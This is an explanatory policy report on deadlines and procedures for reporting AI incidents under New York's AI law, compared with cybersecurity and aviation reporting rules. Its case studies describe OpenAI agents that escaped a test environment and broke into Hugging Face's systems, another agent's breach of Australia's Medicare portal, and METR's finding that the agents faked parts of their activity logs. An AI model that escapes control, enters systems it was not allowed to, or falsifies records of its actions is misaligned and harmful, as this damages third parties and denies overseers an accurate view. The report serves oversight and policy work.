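| Date | Before 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack; exact dates unknown | 11 to 13 July; agents had reached the internet by 8 July |
| Reasons it qualifies | Models evaded the company's controls and attacked another company; staff are checking whether they deceived OpenAI | METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs |
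| Statement | During a test of hacking ability, models left a closed environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI is stopping the tests. It does not yet know the full extent | Agents had also used four accounts on other services |
| Internal use | Yes, the company was testing its own models | The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release |

The first version is incomplete but still useful. Even without knowing how many accounts the agents used, an official who read it could warn other developers to check their own test environments.

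Under the Act, a developer that learns more after its initial report "may" file an amended one, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but does not have to. A company could therefore file four answers with little detail and never update them. A careful developer would set dates for updates, such as one week after the initial report and again when the investigation ends. It would also amend the report at once if it found an important error.

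Amendments are a normal part of reporting early. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published a notice that mentioned a "pre-release model", which many readers would take to mean one about to be released. A week later the company explained that the model was an internal prototype, and disclosed the accounts on other services.

Hugging Face's account changed too, as Dubach describes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Its first notice reported access to limited internal datasets and credentials while staff were still assessing the effects on customers. On 27 July it added a detailed timeline and findings about customer content. It later corrected the stated length of the attack and, on 30 July, its statements about the role of third parties. Dubach thinks the first notice expressed the right level of certainty for its date.

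These changes would look bad only if the first versions had claimed to be complete, so a report should separate what the company has confirmed from what it suspects and what it hasn't yet examined. A company could write "We have found no evidence that the model reached patient records" after searching every log or when it has barely started, so it should also state what it has searched.

### When somebody's life is at risk

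When a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure somebody, the developer has to give the 24-hour notice to the police or another authority suited to the incident, in addition to reporting to DIGIT. The notice is meant to let that authority respond to the emergency, for example by sending an ambulance or shutting down a chemical plant, which DIGIT can't do.

According to DFS's official page on the Act, as reported by Infobae, the 24-hour notice does not replace the 72-hour report. In the hospital case, if the agent could still change other patients' doses, the developer would have to alert a suitable authority by 10 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March and still file with DIGIT by Thursday morning. The 24 hours run from when the developer discovers the danger, so they can also begin after it has filed the 72-hour report. If it found a second hospital with the same problem on Friday,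 it would have to give an urgent notice then, even if it hadn't needed to give one before.

The 24-hour duty has an odd gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that someone has already been harmed. An agent that has escaped its operators' control and is about to injure a patient, but hasn't yet harmed anyone, may be extremely dangerous without counting as a critical safety incident. No sensible company would rely on this gap, and other laws may require a warning. Legislators could easily close it by applying the 24-hour duty to any event in which a frontier model puts lives at imminent risk.

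An emergency procedure shouldn't require anyone to work through the definition before acting. The engineer who discovers the danger should be free to phone the emergency services before lawyers get involved. A delay of several hours could lead to someone's death, which is far worse than the company's embarrassment over a false alarm.

### The deadline for the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack shows how much the starting point of the 72-hour period matters, assuming for illustration that the attack was reportable and that New York's law already applied. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found evidence on 20 July that its agents might be responsible. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, relays a Reuters account that staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July.

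| Date of reasonable belief and discovery | What OpenAI had by then | New York deadline | California deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Possibly some clues in its logs | 21 July | 2 August |
| 19 July | An alert about its own systems | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | Evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

The last row is the most convincing for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI says the alert on 19 July gave no sign of a connection with the attack. It found the link when it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence for those two days.

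A regulator could still argue that the 72 hours began on 19 July, because by that evening responders had stopped a test in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. If those events and the attack on Hugging Face were one incident, the company already had reason to believe that part of it had occurred. The earlier start would make the deadline a day earlier, which is a third of the time allowed.

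OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so counting from any of these dates, it could have met the New York deadline by sending DIGIT much the same information. The announcement alone wouldn't have been enough, because the Act requires a report to the office. Once OpenAI had made the connection, it reported quickly. But the attack had begun on 11 July, and no version of the deadline would have started before OpenAI noticed it.

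### The deadline for the Medicare breach

OpenAI took much longer to report the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An agent researching medical spending got into the portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September.

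The email came just under 83 days after the access. Some accounts imply 84 days, because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent gained access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), for example, gives the American date for the access and the Australian date for the email.

About 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI is known to have documented the breach, and the other 29 after. If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI had reached a reasonable belief on 12 August, the deadline would have been Saturday 15 August in New York and 27 August in California. The email to Australia came 26 days after the New York date and 14 days after the California date.

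Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". New York's reasonable-belief clause follows the same principle. OpenAI also apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

Besides the problem with its date, OpenAI's email went to an address for security tips from the public, where it sat for about 35 hours before staff found it in a daily sweep. They did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent. A company with news this serious should telephone, and keep calling until someone confirms that they have understood.

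The email was also wrong, or at least premature, in stating that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The company's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Services Australia would want to know this immediately so that it could replace the stolen credentials. Amended reports are meant for such corrections, and the company should send the correction to the victim at the same time.

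New York's reporting section requires a developer to report to DIGIT, which may pass the report to other government bodies, but it doesn't require the developer to inform the victim. In a case like this, OpenAI could have complied with New York's law on 15 August while Services Australia still knew nothing. A reporting procedure should therefore include a separate step for contacting anyone whose systems the model has entered.

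### How slow detection buys time

If the 72 hours start when a developer learns of an incident, developers that take longer to find out what their models have done get more time to report. Suppose two developers' agents break into similar systems on 1 June. One developer notices that day and must report by 4 June. The other notices on 1 August and has until 4 August. A third developer that never checks what its agents have done never has to report, even if they did the most damage.

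OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. If New York's law had required OpenAI to report the breach, that review would have started the 72-hour deadline, which the company would have missed by nearly four weeks. A competitor that hadn't searched its old records would not have found a similar breach, so it would have faced no deadline.

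The law can't rely on victims to detect incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, but Services Australia did not detect the Medicare breach. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to examine why government systems had missed it.

The obvious remedy is a duty to monitor. Saunders cites a *TIME* report in which an OpenAI employee said that the company did not monitor its system for testing models by default, unlike its Codex coding platform. There was some monitoring, since OpenAI's report describes alerts from a security tool before the attack. But when OpenAI later ran its automated review system on a set of the agents' runs, it found that the system would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. OpenAI already used this system in its products,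 so better monitoring didn't require new research.

A useful rule would cover any frontier model that a developer trains or tests with its safeguards reduced, and any that has access to the internet or important internal systems. The developer would have to record what the model does, run automated checks on those records while the model is working, and have a person review serious alerts within a fixed number of hours. OpenAI's proposed amendment to California's law would require some of this monitoring.

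The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a company runs five million agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would get 500 false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 83 hours, which is full-time work for roughly ten people. A company with more than $500 million in revenue could afford to employ them, but a small developer would struggle to. So many false alerts would also tire reviewers, who might start to dismiss real ones. A rule could limit the burden by requiring human review only of the most serious kinds of alert, such as an apparent entry into another organisation's system.

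Legislators could instead start the 72 hours when a company should have known about an incident. This would work well for alerts that staff ignored, but it could be unfair in other cases, because investigators can nearly always find a log entry that looks like a warning after an incident. A company couldn't know in advance how much searching a court would later expect, whereas it would know what a monitoring rule required.

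DIGIT could start without new legislation by adding a field to its reporting mechanism for the date on which the developer first detected the incident. The Act lists four things that the mechanism must include, and nothing in that list expressly prevents this addition. Officials could then compare the date of detection with the date of the incident to see whether a company took two days or two months to notice its agents' behaviour. DIGIT's annual report could give the average delay, as long as it kept individual companies anonymous.

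### One incident, several filings

The Paypers notes that large developers will face overlapping duties in three states from January 2027. The Act covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of the developer's frontier models, even if it happens outside New York. If the developer has also signed the EU Code of Practice and the model is on sale in Europe, the filings for the hospital case might look like this.

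| Recipient | Deadline | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, if lives are at imminent risk | Tuesday 2 March, 10 a.m. |
| New York: DIGIT | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 10 a.m. |
| Illinois: the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March |
| California: Cal OES | 15 days from discovery | Tuesday 16 March |
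| European Union authorities | Depends on the type of harm | The company's list of EU deadlines should give the date |

The European row is the easiest to get wrong because the Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm an incident has caused, which can change as the incident develops. If the injured patient dies, or the agent disrupts the whole hospital, the company may have to meet a different deadline from the one it started with. Staff should keep the current European and American deadlines in one table and shouldn't assume that New York's 72 hours is always the shortest.

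The simplest approach is to use the earliest deadline for every filing. California's extra twelve days are of little use to a company that has already written a report for New York. Officials in the two states may also compare the reports, and if Cal OES receives a fuller and slightly different account on 16 March, they may ask why DIGIT still has the old one. A single internal record of the facts, with times in UTC, would help the developer keep its reports consistent. When an important fact changed, staff would update the record and then correct every filing that relied on it.

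New York's law covers only models with some connection to the state, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover an unreleased prototype trained and tested entirely in California. That argument would be weaker if staff in a New York office had worked on the model or used it. Even if the argument succeeded, the developer would still have to follow California's rule and would avoid only one form, so a developer in doubt should probably file in New York anyway.

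### If a federal rule takes over

According to the law firm Davis Polk, DIGIT can accept a substantially equivalent federal rule as an alternative standard only after it adopts a regulation naming that rule. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

To switch, a developer must declare to DIGIT that it intends to follow the federal standard. From then on, it complies with New York's reporting rule to the extent that it meets that standard. The standard could be voluntary guidance with no penalties of its own, but once the developer has opted in, failing to follow it breaks New York law.

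It isn't clear how close a federal rule would have to be to New York's to count as substantially equivalent. A 96-hour deadline might qualify, but a ten-day deadline almost certainly wouldn't. The comparison also includes the 24-hour notice, so a federal rule with a 72-hour report but no provision for emergencies would have an obvious gap. California has a similar clause, but its own deadline is 15 days, so a ten-day federal rule might replace California's reporting duty but not New York's.

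The federal process for reporting AI incidents that Emil Michael is designing could become the first candidate for DIGIT's approval. Even if DIGIT accepts it, developers would be wise to keep their New York procedures ready. DIGIT must revoke its approval if the federal standard stops qualifying, and federal agencies can rewrite a guidance document much faster than legislators can amend a statute. If an agency extended its deadline from three days to thirty, a developer could become subject to the 72-hour rule again after its staff had stopped practising for it.

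## What cybersecurity rules show about short deadlines

Companies had to report computer break-ins and data thefts within days long before any such rule applied to AI. The 72-hour period is most common in cybersecurity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, the DFS cybersecurity rule for financial companies in New York, and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 US law that covers sectors such as energy, health care and information technology, all use it.

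The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of important services to send a first notice within 24 hours, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets the same deadline for makers of devices and software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives listed companies four business days. The table shows where each rule stood in late November 2026.

| Rule | What starts the period | First filing | What follows | Status |
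|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Becoming aware of a breach of personal data | 72 hours | Missing details, in stages | In force; EU governments want 96 hours |
| DFS cybersecurity rule | Determining that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Updates as the facts change | In force |
| CIRCIA | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred | 72 hours | Supplemental reports | Not in force; final rule under White House review |
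| NIS2 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | Fuller notice by 72 hours, final report a month later | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Becoming aware of a severe incident or of a weakness that attackers are using | 24 hours | Fuller notice by 72 hours, then a final report | Reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 |
| SEC rule | Finding that an incident is material | Four business days | Amended filing when missing facts emerge | In force |

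### Same period, different deadlines

Three of these rules give a company 72 hours to make its first filing, but the period starts at a different point in each. CIRCIA's period starts when the company "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). New York's AI law uses nearly the same test.

Deadlines under the EU laws start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. The European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act defines awareness as a "reasonable degree of certainty", according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026). A manufacturer may make an initial assessment first, but must do so as soon as possible. European data protection authorities interpret the GDPR in much the same way.

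The SEC's reporting period usually starts last, because a company must first decide whether the incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures* notes that companies must make this decision without undue delay.

The next table shows how five of the rules would apply to one imaginary break-in in 2027, assuming that all five require it to be reported and that CIRCIA's rule is in force by then.

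| Date | What the company has established | Resulting deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | Enough for a reasonable belief that a serious break-in has occurred | CIRCIA: Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | With reasonable certainty, that an attacker copied customers' data | NIS2 early warning: Wednesday 3 March, 9 a.m. GDPR and the fuller NIS2 notice: Friday 5 March, 9 a.m. |
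| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | A formal determination that an incident has occurred | DFS: Sunday 7 March, 9 a.m. |
| Wednesday 10 March | A finding that the incident is material | SEC: Tuesday 16 March |

The first and last filings are 13 days apart. The company also has some control over the last two starting points, since it decides when to conclude its investigation and when its executives meet to discuss materiality.

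With a later starting point, officials receive fewer false alarms and the company's staff can spend the first two days stopping the attack. This suits the SEC, which wants investors to have reliable information and doesn't have to help contain the attack. It works less well in an emergency, because other companies may be vulnerable to the same attack while the first one is still confirming what happened.

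Reasonable belief therefore seems the right test for AI incidents, although it makes mistaken reports more likely.

### One report or several

A company that reports within 72 hours often knows that something has gone wrong but not why. The rules handle this in different ways.

The GDPR requires a fairly full notice, including the likely consequences of the breach and the organisation's response. The organisation can supply the details in phases, but it must give reasons if it misses the 72-hour deadline. CIRCIA requires one report, then supplemental reports when new information emerges.

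The SEC requires a detailed first filing. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), it must cover the discovery date, the nature and scope of the incident, any stolen or altered data, the possible effect on operations and finances, and the remedies. If some of this information isn't available, the company has to add it in an amendment within four business days of establishing it.

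NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act divide incident reporting into stages, each with its own deadline. The 24-hour warning can be very short. According to *Ready, respond, report*, the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to include at least the EU countries where the manufacturer knows its product is available and, for a severe incident, whether the manufacturer suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The 72-hour notice adds general information about the product, a first assessment, the measures already taken and any steps users can take.

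The final report on a severe incident is due one month after the 72-hour notice. The final report on an exploited weakness is due within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

Filing in stages works much better than a single report when the cause of an incident is unknown. Three days is rather late for a warning, because an automated attack can reach many victims in that time, and it is usually too early for a reliable explanation. Separate deadlines let companies send the warning sooner and take longer to explain the cause.

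OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. On NIS2's timetable, it would have sent a warning by 21 July, a fuller notice by 23 July and a final report by 23 August. METR's finding that the agents had faked parts of their logs came out in late August, so a month would have been tight but about right for the final report. If an incident is still going on after a month, NIS2 has the company file a progress report then and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

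New York's AI law requires only the middle stage, the 72-hour report, apart from a separate 24-hour notice for emergencies. Amended reports are optional, so DIGIT might learn on the third day that a model had attacked another company and never learn why. A compulsory final report would be the most useful NIS2 rule to adopt. It would also have required a company in OpenAI's position after the Medicare breach to correct its early statement about credentials by a fixed date.

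Staged filing takes more work, because a company must write three reports instead of one. The first two are due during the emergency, and the final one usually after it has passed. This could be a serious burden for a company with a dozen reportable incidents a month. It matters less for frontier developers, which should have very few critical safety incidents under the present definition.

Legislators would be wise not to copy the Cyber Resilience Act's rule for exploited weaknesses, which makes the final report due only after a remedy is available. A manufacturer that never finds a remedy may never have to file the report. Software makers can usually write a patch, but an AI developer may not know how to stop a model from behaving in a certain way. The worst flaws could then go longest without a full explanation. A fixed date for the final report, with progress reports if there is still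 no remedy, would avoid this.

### CIRCIA's long delay

CIRCIA's test is the closest to the one in New York's AI law, but nobody has had to report under CIRCIA yet. Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the reporting duties don't begin until CISA's final rule takes effect.

President Biden signed the law in March 2022, and CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026. It held four days of public meetings in June 2026, with more than 1,200 participants, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It then missed a September target and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still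 pending on 11 November. The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the law.

The main reason for the delay seems to be disagreement about how many companies and incidents to cover. CISA estimated that its proposal would apply to about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* reports that many commenters wanted a narrower scope, a lighter burden, clearer terms and a better fit with other federal rules.

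Scope matters so much because small changes in a definition have large effects across 316,000 organisations. If one in fifty had a reportable incident each year, CISA would receive about 6,300 reports, or 17 a day. If a looser definition covered two incidents a year at every organisation, CISA would receive 632,000 reports, or more than 1,700 a day. These rates are illustrative, but they show why companies and officials argue about words such as "substantial".

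Under CISA's proposed definition, an incident must actually jeopardise an information system or the information on it. It must also be substantial, which can mean a large loss of confidentiality or service, a serious effect on safety, major disruption to operations or a significant compromise through a third party. An attack that the company blocks before it does harm would generally not count.

New York's legislators avoided CIRCIA's delay by writing the definition and the deadline into the AI statute itself. Developers must report from 1 January 2027 whether or not DIGIT has issued any rules. However, a definition in a statute is harder to correct than one in agency rules.

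CIRCIA will give the government stronger means of finding out what happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that CISA will be able to demand information by subpoena and that the government can go to court. The proposed rule would also require companies to keep records related to a reported incident for two years.

A similar duty to keep records would help with AI, but it would have to start before anyone reports an incident. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach only because it had kept its old records. A developer that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days can't discover in August what an agent did in June.

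### A longer deadline for Europe's data breaches

While California considers cutting its deadline for reporting AI incidents to 48 hours, the EU is considering a longer deadline for reporting personal data breaches. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72 hours to 96 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of simpler digital rules. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that it also supports 96 hours. The European Parliament hasn't settled its position, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* says that negotiations can't begin until it does. The 72-hour deadline still applies.

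The proposal would also change which breaches an organisation has to report, which probably matters more than the extra day. Today it must report a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the proposal it would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*.

Suppose a clinic emails a list of 200 patients' appointment times to the wrong company, which promises to delete it. The clinic probably has to report the mistake under the current rule, because there is some risk, but probably wouldn't have to under the new test. If the list also included the patients' diagnoses and somebody had posted it online, the clinic would have to report it under either rule.

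There is a good case for the higher threshold. A regulator can do very little about the clinic's first mistake, and reading about it leaves staff less time to deal with a theft of bank details. The change would also match the test for telling the people affected, as Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* points out, so an organisation would make one decision instead of two.

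But a higher reporting threshold would hide some patterns from regulators. If fifty clinics using the same software make the same small mistake, the common cause would show up only when their reports are read together. A higher threshold also makes an organisation judge the size of the risk when it knows least about the breach, much as the deception clause in New York's AI law does. Privacy officers can at least compare a new breach with thousands of past ones.

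The EU plan partly addresses this with a standard form and practical guidance from the European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators. Both would be useful for AI, whatever threshold legislators choose.

Delaying most GDPR reports by a day would probably do little harm, because someone who steals a list of email addresses can misuse it for years. But an AI agent that is still inside another company's systems can do much more damage in a fourth day. The EU's change is therefore weak evidence that 72 hours is too short for AI.

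### When the report is public

Most cyber reports go to officials in confidence, but the SEC's rule requires a public filing, which the attacker can also read. A company may have to announce a break-in before it has fully removed the intruder, although the US Attorney General can allow a delay to protect national security or public safety.

Five banking associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the requirement. According to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025), companies and other critics have called the rule ambiguous and its deadlines too tight, and two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already raised the same concerns as the banks. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists letters from a bank, a manufacturers' association and a coalition of consumer and privacy groups.

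The rule remains in force. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, is overhauling what listed companies must disclose, but it isn't yet clear whether he will change the rule on cyber incidents. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) expects some of the final rules from the overhaul in early 2027.

It seems better to keep the first report on an AI incident confidential. A public notice on the third day could tell other people how to misuse a model before the developer has fixed it. A company that expects press coverage will also have its lawyers review every sentence, which takes time and removes detail. But a report that stays secret forever doesn't help customers or researchers, so the developer could publish an account once the danger has passed.

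### Duplicate reports and the single portal

The most common complaint about cyber rules is that companies have to report the same event several times. CIRCIA's proposed rule would cover about 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that already report cyber incidents to the US Defense Department (Infosecurity Magazine), nearly a quarter of all the organisations covered. Because other reporting duties would stay in place, a listed contractor would also have to file with the SEC if an incident was material (Mondaq, *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*).

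CIRCIA partly solves the problem of duplicate reporting. A company doesn't have to file with CISA if it has already reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The government then does the work of passing on reports, as it should. But this helps only if the agencies sign such agreements, and it doesn't affect state or foreign rules.

The EU has the same problem across its 27 member states. A Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) lists five laws under which a company may have to report the same event to different authorities in different countries. The five are the GDPR, NIS2 and the laws on financial firms' digital resilience, electronic identification and the physical resilience of critical services.

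The Commission's solution was a single portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies would file there, and the portal would pass the information to the right authorities. Conventus Law adds that ENISA would build the portal on the Cyber Resilience Act's platform and that companies should be able to retrieve their earlier filings.

Several governments objected that the system would be complex and could endanger information systems and national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Germany's comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) show that it drafted a common position with France, Italy and the Netherlands. The security worry is understandable, since a database of serious incidents across the continent would be a very attractive target for spies.

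The Council now wants one national portal in each member state, supported by an EU-level information point. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) says the plan also includes more uniform notices and clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents. A company that works in one country would gain almost as much as under the Commission's plan, but one that works in twelve might gain much less, depending on how well the national portals cooperate.

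The platform that ENISA opened in September for the Cyber Resilience Act is an early test of central filing. A manufacturer submits one notice to a national response team, normally in the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. That team passes the notice to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. ENISA usually receives a copy at once, but in exceptional circumstances the manufacturer can limit what the agency receives at first.

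Help Net Security also lists practical problems. If a manufacturer picks the wrong national team, its notice may be invalid and it may have to start again. Staff have to type each notice into a web form because the platform doesn't connect automatically to companies' own software. The platform is available only in English and can't yet accept voluntary reports of near misses.

ENISA sensibly lets a company's representative file up to 20 notices before the authorities have finished verifying that person's connection with the company. A small AI developer that has never dealt with DIGIT could need the same leniency if it has to report an incident in the middle of the night.

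A shared portal lets a company report an incident under several laws with one form. But if five laws have five reporting thresholds and three starting points for their deadlines, the company still needs a lawyer to work out whether and when it must report. Common definitions would save more work than a shared portal, but they are harder to agree on.

For AI, the three American states have already done much of this by defining a critical safety incident in the same way. They could also accept one another's forms. Because there are so few developers, a secure shared form would probably be enough, without an elaborate portal.

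### What carries over to AI

Cybersecurity's lessons about deadlines apply fairly well to AI, but its definitions apply less well because most cyber rules are written for cases where the reporting company is the victim of an outside attacker.

Under a rule like CIRCIA, Hugging Face would have had to report the attack on its systems, but OpenAI would have had no duty to report its agents' role. Such a rule would have failed in the Medicare case, because Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach. A rule for AI has to put the duty on the developer, because only the developer has the model's logs.

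An AI developer also has more reason than a hacked company to keep quiet. When it reports harm that its product caused to someone else, it supplies evidence for a lawsuit, whereas a company that reports being hacked can expect some sympathy. Hacked companies may still face fines for poor security, but the difference makes it riskier to rely on voluntary reporting in AI.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest cyber rule to what AI needs, because manufacturers have to report on their own products. It covers severe incidents that are "capable of" harming a product's ability to protect important data or functions, so manufacturers sometimes have to report before any damage occurs. But they have to report a weakness only if they have reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it, which excludes thousands of ordinary bugs. An AI law could similarly require developers to report when a model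 breaks out of a test environment, but not whenever they find that it might.

Cybersecurity also has an established vocabulary for describing events. On 9 November CISA released a new voluntary reporting form that includes questions from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use. MeriTalk explains that the common terms let CISA compare reports and find connections between incidents that seem unrelated. AI developers have no equally settled terms, so one company could report a "sandbox escape" where another would report "unexpected network access" for the same kind of event. DIGIT could add a short list of standard categories to its form, with room for events that fit none of them.

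Containment also differs. A hacked company can often lock out the intruder and rebuild its machines. When a model misbehaves, copies of it may be running in other tests or serving millions of customers, and they may all have the same flaw. The developer should therefore state in its first notice where else the model is running and whether it has restricted the model there. New York's form doesn't have to include a question about this, but an official judging the danger would want to know it before almost anything else.

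Some AI incidents will fall under the cyber rules. New York's AI law, for example, leaves out a theft of model weights that hurts nobody, but a large developer would probably have to report one to CISA within 72 hours, unless the final CIRCIA rule is much narrower than the proposal. Information technology is one of CIRCIA's 16 sectors, and such a theft is a serious loss of confidential information. DIGIT might not learn of the theft unless CISA agreed to share the report.

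## What aviation shows about getting people to report

Most of the cybersecurity and AI rules described above require companies to report. Aviation also collects reports from individual pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, many of whom describe their own mistakes. In the United States these reports go to NASA, because few pilots would admit mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences.

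### Separate channels in the United States

| Channel | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident notice | The aircraft's operator | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates |
| Defect report | The manufacturer | Dangerous failures, malfunctions and defects | 24 hours | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates |
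| Confidential report | Anyone in aviation | Near misses, hazards and mistakes | None, but protection from penalties requires a report within 10 days | NASA, which does neither |

*Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR, 1988) requires notice of any flight on which somebody dies or suffers a serious injury, such as a broken leg, or the aircraft suffers substantial damage. It also requires notice of some serious incidents even if nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls or an airliner landing on a taxiway. Damage to other people's property counts if it exceeds $25,000, compared with $1 billion in the state AI laws.

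The operator gives the NTSB whatever basic facts it has. It must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but after a serious incident it files one only if the NTSB asks. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and all flight and voice recordings until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them.

The NTSB investigates the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or order an airline to do anything. Federal law also keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company has less reason to treat the NTSB's investigators as opponents. The NTSB's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,436 investigative reports and 131 new recommendations in the year, across all the types of transport the agency covers.

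Manufacturers must report to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a reportable defect has occurred, according to the rule text reproduced by ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair companies. They don't have to report failures they determine were caused by improper maintenance or use. Because the 24 hours start with the manufacturer's own determination, a manufacturer can delay the report by delaying the determination, a weakness that New York's reasonable-belief test avoids.

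### An FAA scheme that pilots didn't trust

The confidential channel grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the way into Dulles airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the NTSB found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

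The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. On the report form, it promised no disciplinary action over incidents that people reported within five days. But according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports.

Reynard, who directed the later NASA system, describes the same misgivings in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, explaining that people hesitate to describe their errors to an authority that can punish them, whatever it promises. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no enforcement powers, to design and run a new system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

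### From a pilot's report to an alert

A report takes about half an hour to write. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens next:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days and look for urgent hazards.
2. They combine it with any other reports on the same event, and may telephone the person who sent it to clarify details.
3. They remove everything that could identify that person, and send back the part of the form with the name on it, stamped with the date.
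4. They classify selected reports with standard terms and add them to a public database.
5. NASA destroys the originals.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof that they reported, and NASA keeps no copy. Analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

If analysts see a hazard, they notify whoever can fix it, using an alert bulletin for urgent hazards and a "for your information" notice for less urgent ones. Some of both are also discussed on a monthly call with the FAA. NASA can't compel a response, but in 2023, after an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a warning "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. Everyone else can learn from a monthly newsletter and the public database.

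Most reports don't lead to an alert. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250. The others may still be useful, because Reynard's staff found that reports which looked trivial alone could point to an important cause when read together.

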